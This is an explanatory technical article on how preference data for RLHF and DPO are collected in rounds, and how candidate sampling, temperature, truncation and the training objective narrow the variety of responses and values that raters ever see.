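# How sampled candidates and the order of collection shape what preference training learns

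## How preference data are collected in rounds

Preference training uses choices between responses to shape a language model's behaviour. It comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. A rater, either a person or a model standing in for one, reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best. Training then makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

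The responses usually come from a language model, often the one being trained. Developers tend to collect preference data in repeated rounds. In each round, they sample responses, collect choices between them, and update the model. They then sample from the updated model in the next round.

### One prompt, one round

Suppose a user writes that her sister wants to put her savings into a café and that the plan looks bad, and asks what to say. The model in training is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses, giving each response *a* to the prompt *x* a probability π(a | x). Sampling draws a response from this distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. Say that two draws produce one reply advising frankness and another advising encouragement with a few gentle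 questions. These two replies are the candidate set, and the rater picks the one advising frankness.

In theory one could describe the raters by a preference matrix, a table that gives, for every pair of responses, the probability that raters prefer the first. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, treat each recorded choice as a random draw with the probability in the table. The table for all possible texts is far too large to fill in, so most methods assume that it has a simple structure. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score r(x, a) and lets score differences fix the choice probabilities:

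P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The assumption is strong. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. It also rules out cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Dong and colleagues call the model a useful approximation that may miss some of the complexity of human preferences.

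The developer now fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Fitting minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the recorded choices, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The fitted network will output a score for any text, but its scores for kinds of reply that no rater compared are extrapolations.

Next comes the update of the policy. The usual objective is

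J(π) = average of r(x, a) over the policy's responses − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, typically the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and training penalises the policy π for moving away from it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The coefficient η sets the strength of the penalty. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of openly released models, gives two reasons for the penalty: it stabilises training, and it makes it harder for the policy to reach high reward-model scores with text that people rate poorly.

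The objective has an exact solution:

π₁(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/η) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the new policy is the reference policy reweighted by the scores. If the frank reply leads the encouraging one by 1 point and η is 1, the odds between them shift by a factor of about 2.7. With η at 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues use, the factor is about 22,000. A response to which the reference policy gave probability zero stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

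Nobody can compute this solution directly for a large model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic reinforcement-learning method here, approaches it by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and adjusting the policy in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It solves the equation above for r, so that a response's score becomes η · log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves a loss the developer can minimise on the recorded pairs themselves:

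−log σ( η log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − η log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

With perfect optimisation both routes end at the same policy.

The updated policy then generates the candidates for the next round. After many choices like the first one, the next rater may well be choosing between two sampled replies to the café question that both advise frankness.

### On-policy and off-policy candidates

On-policy sampling draws candidates from the current policy. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly requires using the most recent version of the model for every update. Lambert points out that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines off-policy collection as gathering data independently of the model's learning process. This is generally easier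 because ready-made datasets exist.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a fixed dataset that pairs responses from Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, with responses from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The policy being trained generates none of these responses, so the comparisons don't change as it learns.

Developers collect preference data in rounds because the policy changes during training. *Llama 2* states that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses unlike those it has seen, so Meta gathered fresh comparisons from the latest models before each new tuning iteration. The policy can move far from its starting point. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work in which the trained policy gave its whole responses, on average, more than e^25 (roughly 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. Comparisons collected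 before training would contain few responses like these.

### What developers have documented

The early papers are the most informative. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the comparisons came from models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models already trained with PPO, so repeated rounds played a small part. The paper's sampling temperature of 1 applies to the responses that the reward model scored during PPO, not to the candidates that people ranked.

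Anthropic did lean on repetition. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two. The helpfulness data came in three parts:

- 44,000 comparisons used responses from an initial model that had had no preference training.
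- 52,000 used responses that a preference model, fitted to the first part, had picked out as the best of a batch, most often of 16. Raters at this stage were choosing among replies that earlier choices had already screened.
- 22,000 came from RLHF models that Anthropic replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

Anthropic often ran several model snapshots at once, partly out of concern that RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, and so makes the comparison data less varied too. For each iteration, it trained a new model on the old and new comparisons together instead of continuing to train the previous model.

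Meta used two responses per prompt. For Llama 2, these came from different model variants at varying temperatures, to increase diversity. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive RLHF versions, each starting again from the base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds. After each round, Meta deployed several models trained on different data mixes, and the two responses to a prompt again came from two different models. Annotators could also edit the response they had chosen, or prompt the model to revise it, which gave some prompts a third, better response. Editing is one of the few documented ways for a rater to add text to the data that no model had sampled. Meta trained reward models on every comparison available at the time but used only the latest batches for DPO, so a choice from the first round could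 affect the final policy only indirectly.

Raters do not always see every sampled response. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per instruction but sent only two for labelling, and got the best results when they chose the two that the policy scored closest together. *onPanda* (2026), which presents a newer annotation tool, uses ranking four samples as one of two mainstream baselines.

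*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) is the most recent open description with all the settings. It samples five responses per prompt at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 (each token comes from the smallest group of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability). The sampling model changes at every iteration. A model rates the responses (GPT-4o in the main runs), and GPT-4o also supplies a sixth response for each prompt. Responses scoring at least five count as positives and pair with any response that scores at least two points lower. Each iteration's training set also includes at most 30% of the previous iteration's pairs, 15% of those from the iteration before that, and so on.

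Little is public about how preference data were collected for the most widely used models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) checked the published documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen against ten questions about objectives and data. He found no further information on how OpenAI selected prompts or annotators for GPT-4 and its successors, and none on the volume of preference data for Gemini. His list does not cover which model produced the candidates or at what temperature. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He describes a typical commercial contract as delivering weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks serve partly for calibration, and teams can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, so the week in which a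 rater works can affect whether their choices are used.

### What candidates and order might change

Two claims follow from this procedure. The first is that the candidates limit what raters can express. A rater who thinks the best answer to the café question is to ask what the sister hopes to get out of the business cannot say so by choosing between a frank reply and an encouraging one. Lambert stresses that "chosen" only means better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. A model acting as the rater has the same limitation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, found that strong contrast within pairs was critical for DPO, and that pairs lost their meaningful contrast when all the models supplying the responses were too good.

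The other claim is that the order of collection can change the final policy. Training is path-dependent if the final policy depends on the order in which developers collected the choices, with each rater's preferences held fixed. A test would fix the starting policy, the training method, the prompts, the raters, each rater's preference matrix and the number of choices each rater makes. One set of runs would consult raters who favour frankness in the early rounds and raters who favour gentleness in the late ones, and another set would reverse the order. The test has to let the candidates differ, since earlier raters' choices shape the policy that generates them. A systematic difference between the results of many runs in each order would show path dependence.

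Measuring the effect of collection order takes many runs because even two runs in the same order will differ. Sampling and the shuffling of training data are random, and a rater's choice between close candidates is partly random. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward modelling on a dataset with four annotations per comparison, handles this by drawing one of the four at random for training and reporting all results across 30 random seeds. With only one run per order, a difference in results could come from either the order or the seed.

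In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated judgments after three days with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Stable preferences could also produce this result. A rater with a constant 80% chance of choosing the better-liked response in every pair would agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Developers suspect that raters do drift during collection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, and suggests that exposure to stronger models may have changed their expectations. If late raters differ from early ones, we can't attribute a difference in the final policy to order alone. Yang and colleagues raised the same concern about annotators varying across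 batches, and used a fixed reward model as the rater instead.

The order in which a model trains on stored comparisons is distinct from the order in which they were collected. Dong and colleagues continued each iteration from the previous checkpoint, whereas earlier projects had restarted from the initial model. They describe the data as the same but in a different order, and saw no loss of performance. This is mildly reassuring about training order, but they looked at overall performance, and a policy could shift from gentle to frank advice without lowering its benchmark scores. Restarting each round from the same model on pooled data, as Anthropic did, removes most of this effect, so the order of collection could then matter mainly through the candidates.

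The order of collection should not change the optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reference policy stays fixed, all comparisons remain in use, and every kind of response comes up often enough for its score to be learned. This is because the formula for π₁ depends only on the reference policy, the scores and η, not on when raters made their choices. Actual pipelines don't meet all these conditions. Llama 3's DPO stage dropped the older batches, and every pipeline described here shows its raters only a handful of the practically unlimited possible responses.

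## How temperature and set size decide which options are shown

When a developer samples two or four replies to a prompt, the rater sees very little of what the policy could have written. A given kind of reply reaches the rater only if the policy produces it often enough to appear in a small sample. The developer can change which kinds appear by drawing more candidates or adjusting the temperature. The effect of drawing more is easy to calculate, but temperature has a much less regular effect, and at some settings raising it makes a rare kind of reply even rarer.

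### How often a rare reply appears

Take the café question again, and suppose that 2% of the policy's replies ask what the sister hopes to get out of the business. Call this share p. A single sampled reply is of some other kind with probability 1 − p. Each candidate is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the chance that all k candidates are of other kinds is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is of the rare kind is therefore

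P(appears) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a reply has probability p = 0.02 of being sampled each time, a rater who sees k = 4 independently sampled candidates has a 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, chance of seeing it at least once. A developer would need 35 candidates to raise that chance to at least 50%, and 149 to raise it to at least 95%.

The rater also needs something to compare the reply with. If both replies in a pair ask about the sister's hopes, the choice between them reveals nothing about whether the rater likes that approach. A pair contains a contrast when the first reply is of the rare kind and the second is not, or the other way round:

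P(contrast) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.02, 3.9% of pairs contain a contrast. The formula is symmetric, so raters have just as few chances to vote against frankness when a policy gives frank advice 98% of the time. The share is highest at p = 0.5, where half of all pairs contain a contrast.

| Share of replies of this kind (p) | Pair contains a contrast | Appears in a set of four | Appears in a set of nine |
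|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 16.6% |
| 4% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 30.7% |
| 12.5% | 21.9% | 41.4% | 69.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 93.8% | 99.8% |

Longer rankings, like the sets of up to nine used for InstructGPT, produce more comparisons, but the average share of pairs that contain a contrast is still 2p(1 − p).

Meta drew the two replies in a pair from different models. If the models produce the rare kind of reply with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of a contrast is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Pairing a model at 2% with one at 30% gives 31%. Pairing two different models that are both at 2% gives 3.9%, the same as drawing both replies from one of them, so a second model helps only if it produces the rare kind at a different rate.

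Some answers realistically make up only a few per cent of responses. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1. A language model then labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a glacier in 2.9% and a candle in 2.3%. If a developer drew four candidates at random from this pool, all four would mention a river 42% of the time, and a candle would appear in about 9% of sets. Even these figures overstate the pool's variety, because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, the river's share was 85.1%, so a set of four would be slightly more likely than not to contain only rivers.

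### What temperature does to a token and to a whole reply

A language model assigns each possible next token a probability q. Sampling at temperature T replaces it with

q_T(token) = q(token)^(1/T) / (sum of q^(1/T) over all tokens)

As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, higher values bring them closer to equal, and a temperature of 0 always yields the most likely token. If one token is 49 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 49^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T.

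Suppose one early token determines which kind of reply the policy writes, and at temperature 1 the usual opening has a 98% probability and the rare one 2%, or odds of 49 to 1. Temperature 2 takes the square root of those odds, making them 7 to 1. This raises the rare kind's probability to 12.5% and its chance of appearing in a set of four to 41%. At temperature 0.7, the setting in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the odds become about 260 to 1, and the rare kind appears in only 1.5% of sets of four.

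Most differences between replies depend on more than one token. Gentleness, for example, comes from many small choices of wording. Suppose a reply counts as gentle only if five separate choices all go the gentle way, each with a 46% chance. The chance of a gentle reply is then 2.1%, about the same as before. Sampling at temperature 2 raises each choice only to 48% and the total to 2.5%. Even at unlimited temperature, where each choice has a 50% chance, the total would be only 3.1%.

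A higher temperature can also make a kind of reply rarer. Suppose the reply needs an opening that has a 2% chance of being sampled, followed by 20 tokens that each have a 95% chance of keeping it on course. At temperature 1, the whole reply has a probability of 0.72%. Temperature 2 raises the opening's probability to 12.5% but lowers the probability at each later token to 81%, so the probability of the whole reply falls to 0.20%.

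Samplers apply temperature one token at a time, which *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls myopic. One could instead raise the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T, but normalising the results so that they sum to one would require a sum over every possible text. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), the two methods differ because ordinary sampling normalises at every token, while whole-text scaling normalises once, over complete sequences.

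*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that raising the temperature token by token can lower the entropy of the texts, which measures how evenly probability spreads over them. Scaling whole texts instead makes entropy rise with temperature, as expected. In the paper's example, the first choice is split 51% to 49%. The likelier option leads to another nearly even choice, while the other leads to a choice where one option has a 99% probability. At a temperature of 0.1, about 60% of texts take the likelier branch, where the next choice is still fairly open. Raising the temperature to 0.5 cuts that share to 52% and sends more texts down the more predictable branch, which lowers entropy by more than the more even first choice raises it. Above 0.5, the predictable branch also starts to become more varied, and entropy rises again.

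### The price of high temperature

The 12.5% figure was for a choice between only two tokens. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands, and a higher temperature raises the probability of all the unlikely ones, most of which would be mistakes. If, at temperature 1, one sensible token has 99% of the probability and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1%, at one in a million each, the chance of nonsense at that step is about 20% at temperature 1.3 and 91% at temperature 2. Real distributions have less regular tails, but this effect is why replies can become incoherent quite suddenly as the temperature rises.

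La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models small enough for a consumer graphics card. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas, and the other seven lost at most 10. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no gradable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while wrong answers did not increase. The test used exam questions rather than requests for advice, and larger models may hold up better. Still, an incoherent candidate is useless for learning about values, since the rater will pick the coherent reply whatever it recommends.

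According to La Rosa, default temperatures usually lie between 0.6 and 1.0. Developers also use truncation, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. On each fragile model and task, the best truncation method brought accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

But truncation removes unlikely text whether it is a mistake or an unusual opinion. In the café example, the usual opening holds 98% of the probability. That exceeds the 95% that top-p sampling at 0.95 has to keep, so the sampler discards everything else and the rare opening gets a probability of exactly zero. If that opening was the only route to the rare kind of reply, p is also zero, and 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero no matter how many candidates, k, are drawn. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives a real example from GPT-2, an older model, which assigns "is"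 a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". Top-p at 0.95 would then rule out "was", which is also a good continuation.

Min-p, a newer method, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. At the common setting of 0.05, it would remove the 2% opening too. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens (often 40), would keep it.

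The order in which software applies temperature and truncation also affects which options survive. llama.cpp, a program for running open models, truncates first by default, so the rare opening is removed whatever the temperature. If the software applies temperature first, the usual opening drops to 87.5% at temperature 2 and no longer fills the 95% quota alone, so the rare one survives. In this two-token example, the switch comes at a temperature of about 1.3. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss such a change. Applying temperature first has a drawback, though. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) notes that a high temperature can flatten the distribution so much that top-p lets very improbable tokens through, which makes the text less coherent.

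### Which values reach the candidate set

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured coverage directly along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Their prompts were everyday requests, such as asking for productivity hacks or for help talking to one's mother.

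Twenty-one models answered these prompts at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged which way each response leaned compared with a fixed "balanced" response. A set of four candidates counted as covering a value if at least one response leaned towards it. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets covered traditional values and 30% covered survival values.

The candidate sets printed in the paper make these numbers less surprising. GPT-4o's four replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked in some form what was on the user's mind.

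The percentages are rough because the judge agreed with human labels on about 80% of English test comparisons for the traditional dimension and 89% for survival. The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, respondents chose among replies written to express different values, and the models' English responses matched only 41% of the individual preference scores. Unpopularity explains at most part of the rarity. Respondents could also choose an ordinary reply from Llama 3.3, which they did 61% of the time in the United States but only 35% in India.

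We can use the appearance formula to estimate p from coverage. If p were the same for every prompt and model, 15% coverage of traditional values in sets of four would imply p = 1 − 0.85^(1/4), or about 4%. For survival values, p would be about 8.5%. Raising the coverage of traditional values to 60% would take about 23 independent candidates per prompt. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four candidates by having one model write them together, a form of negatively correlated sampling.

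Twenty-three candidates is a minimum, because p surely varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a quarter of the prompts have p = 0.2 for traditional values and the rest have p = 0. Coverage in sets of four would again be about 15%, but no number of candidates could raise it above 25%. The average p alone doesn't show whether a value is unlikely on every prompt or never comes up on most of them, and larger sets would help much only in the first case.

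### Does a higher temperature help?

Zhang and colleagues compared temperature 1 with lower settings and found no monotonic relation between temperature and the coverage of values. Their supporting plots show each model's average position on the two dimensions, not how often a rare value appeared in a set. The results are decent evidence that ordinary temperatures don't steadily shift a model's values, but the study didn't test higher temperatures, such as 1.5.

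Other studies do find that raising the temperature increases diversity of meaning. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports a reliable rise, though a much smaller one when the prompt used the full chat template, the fixed layout that chat models normally receive and that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 responses per prompt at six temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and also found a rise. The gain was modest by one standard, since having the model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as having it think in English at 2.0.

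These results are compatible, because replies can differ in content while expressing the same value. A model at a higher temperature might recommend a different productivity app each time and never suggest prayer or a duty to one's family. Variety of wording is an even poorer guide to variety of values than variety of content is. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found at least as much variety of vocabulary at temperature 1 as at 0 in every case but one, while *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the same change had no systematic effect on broader measures of style.

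A large increase in vocabulary can go with less variety of meaning. The most extreme example is in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), where copies of a model talked to one another for hundreds of rounds. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the accumulated vocabulary about 36-fold, while the semantic distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. The effect was not monotonic between those two settings. Models in long conversations respond to their own earlier output, so this result doesn't carry over directly to four separate replies to one prompt.

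Researchers disagree about how to measure similarity in meaning. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within a model's responses to a query was above 0.8. At temperature 2 with min-p truncation, near-duplicates were less common, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

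Schaeffer and colleagues objected that a similarity score of 0.8 doesn't show that two responses share an idea. They took pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* crossed that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remained after this correction. For preference data, this is a reason to count kinds of reply, as the coverage measure does, rather than average similarity scores.

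Within the usual range, temperature also seems to affect diversity much less than training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a base model, one with no post-training, at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6. Embedding diversity was 11% lower at 0.6, although top-p also rose from 0.7 to 0.95, which may have hidden part of the effect. Diversity was 62% lower in a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning than in the base model.

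## Why trained models offer similar candidates

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In each, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. When a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of response, researchers call it mode collapse, after "mode", the statistical term for a peak in a distribution. More than one step of training contributes to it, and part of it follows from the training objective itself, even when training works perfectly.

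### How the objective magnifies a small preference

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/η). Dividing the optimal probability of response *a* by that of response *b* cancels the normalising term and leaves

π₁(a | x) / π₁(b | x) = [π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] · e^((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/η)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect of an η of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one ends up about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time.

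If 60% of raters prefer *a* to *b*, the preference odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the formula, training to the optimum multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds raised to the power 1/η. Suppose the reference policy advises frankness about the café 20 times as often as it asks what the sister hopes to get out of the business. The table gives the odds of the frank reply against the question after this training.

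| Raters who prefer the frank reply | η = 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 55% | 24 to 1 | 149 to 1 | 10 billion to 1 |
| 60% | 30 to 1 | 1,150 to 1 | 8 × 10^18 to 1 |
| 40% | 13 to 1 | 1 to 2.9 | 1 to 2 × 10^16 |

When raters like both replies equally, the frank one remains 20 times as likely as the other, whatever the value of η. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that any two responses with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, so no amount of preference data showing that raters are indifferent will change it.

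To become as likely as the usual reply, the rarer one needs a score lead of η · ln 20. At an η of 0.1, about 57% of raters have to prefer it. At 0.01, 50.7% is enough, and any larger majority makes the rarer reply dominant. So a weak penalty strongly favours whichever reply has the higher score, even if it was originally the rarer one, provided training has learned the scores correctly. GX-Chen and colleagues saw this switch in a simulation with two good answers, where the rarer one scored 1.0 and the more common one 0.75. By the formula, the switch should come at an η of about 0.13, and the trained policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

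*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but a response with a probability above zero can still be too rare for any rater to see, as the rarer reply is at odds of 8 × 10^18 to 1.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to the form of the penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀). This is the reverse KL divergence, which has a reputation for making a model settle on one peak of a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from models too simple for their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks, so if it ends up with one, the objective's optimum may have had only one. Switching to the forward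 divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), changes the formula for the optimum, but with a weak penalty this optimum is often just as concentrated.

### Why equally good answers can drift apart

Training runs don't reach the optimum exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. It could explain the runs that settled on 1 only if the starting ratio was already extreme.

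Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the learning process. They analyse a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes and raises its average reward in tiny steps, with no KL penalty. Let p_i be the current probability of outcome *i*, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then

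rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Suppose that 60% of replies to the café question advise frankness, 3% ask about the sister's hopes and 37% are useless. The first two kinds earn a reward of 1 and the useless kind earns 0. The average reward is 0.63, so the first two kinds each have an advantage of 0.37. The right-hand side is then 0.60 × 0.37 − 0.03 × 0.37, or about 0.21, so the frank reply's lead grows. Both kinds earn the same reward, but the learner samples the frank one 20 times as often and therefore reinforces it 20 times as much.

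Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable under this objective, but their equation implies that the drift slows when good answers tie exactly, because the advantages shrink towards zero as the useless replies disappear. If every reply earned the same reward from the start, the ratio wouldn't change. They tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each sample's reward with the average of its group, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

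The equation is consistent with the fixed ratio of 20 to 1, because it describes the path of training without a penalty and the ratio is the endpoint of training with one. A run with a very weak penalty, or one that developers stop early, may never get near that endpoint.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the raters in the example have judged replies only on their merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people also favour text because it is familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They point to psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and tend to take easily read statements as true. To model the bias, they split the score in two:

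r(x, a) = r_true(x, a) + α · log π₀(a | x)

The first term is the response's real usefulness. The second uses the log-probability of the text under a pretrained model as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The original equation also has a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Substituting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives a factor of e^((α/η) · log π₀), which equals π₀^(α/η). Combining it with the π₀ already in the formula gives

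π₁(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, a)/η), where γ = 1 + α/η

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1. If two replies are equally useful, training raises the reference odds between them to the power γ. With η at 0.1, an α of 0.05 turns odds of 20 to 1 into 89 to 1. An α of 0.1 turns them into 400 to 1, which cuts the rarer reply's share of the two from 4.8% to 0.25%. Among equally useful responses, this has the same effect as sampling whole texts at a temperature of 1/γ. A weaker KL penalty makes the sharpening worse, because a smaller η increases γ.

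Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

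These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They use the log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula for γ. Equally correct responses can also differ in usefulness. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't showing a bias. The derivation uses the pretrained model as the reference policy, though developers normally use the fine-tuned model.

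### What the example answers contribute

Much of the diversity disappears before preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't be the whole explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models continue poems and scored how much the continuations of each poem differed in meaning, on a scale up to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers reduced this to 20.8%, and DPO reduced it to 10.8%, so more than two-thirds of the loss occurred before DPO.

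Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example answers. If a prompt has only one example answer, the best possible fit gives that answer a probability of one. In practice a model also generalises across prompts, so it learns the range of approaches and phrasings in the whole dataset. When most of the examples come from one or two other models, this range is likely to be narrow.

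The method itself doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity with the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same. It divides the model's collision probability by that of the people the model should resemble. If people split evenly between two survey answers, two of them give the same answer half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time, two of its responses match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the ratio is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than the people's.

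Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data the ratios for all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. In theory, this should happen because the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1.

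With enough data, a model's diversity approaches that of its examples. Developers can expect something like human variety if they fine-tune on thousands of people's own answers, but only a single assistant's variety if they fine-tune on its polished replies.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show how quickly one-sided examples can make a model favor that side. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models to give only one side's answers. After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the supervised models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. The shift carried over to topics absent from the training data and to answers in the model's own words. DPO and RLHF also produced this shift.

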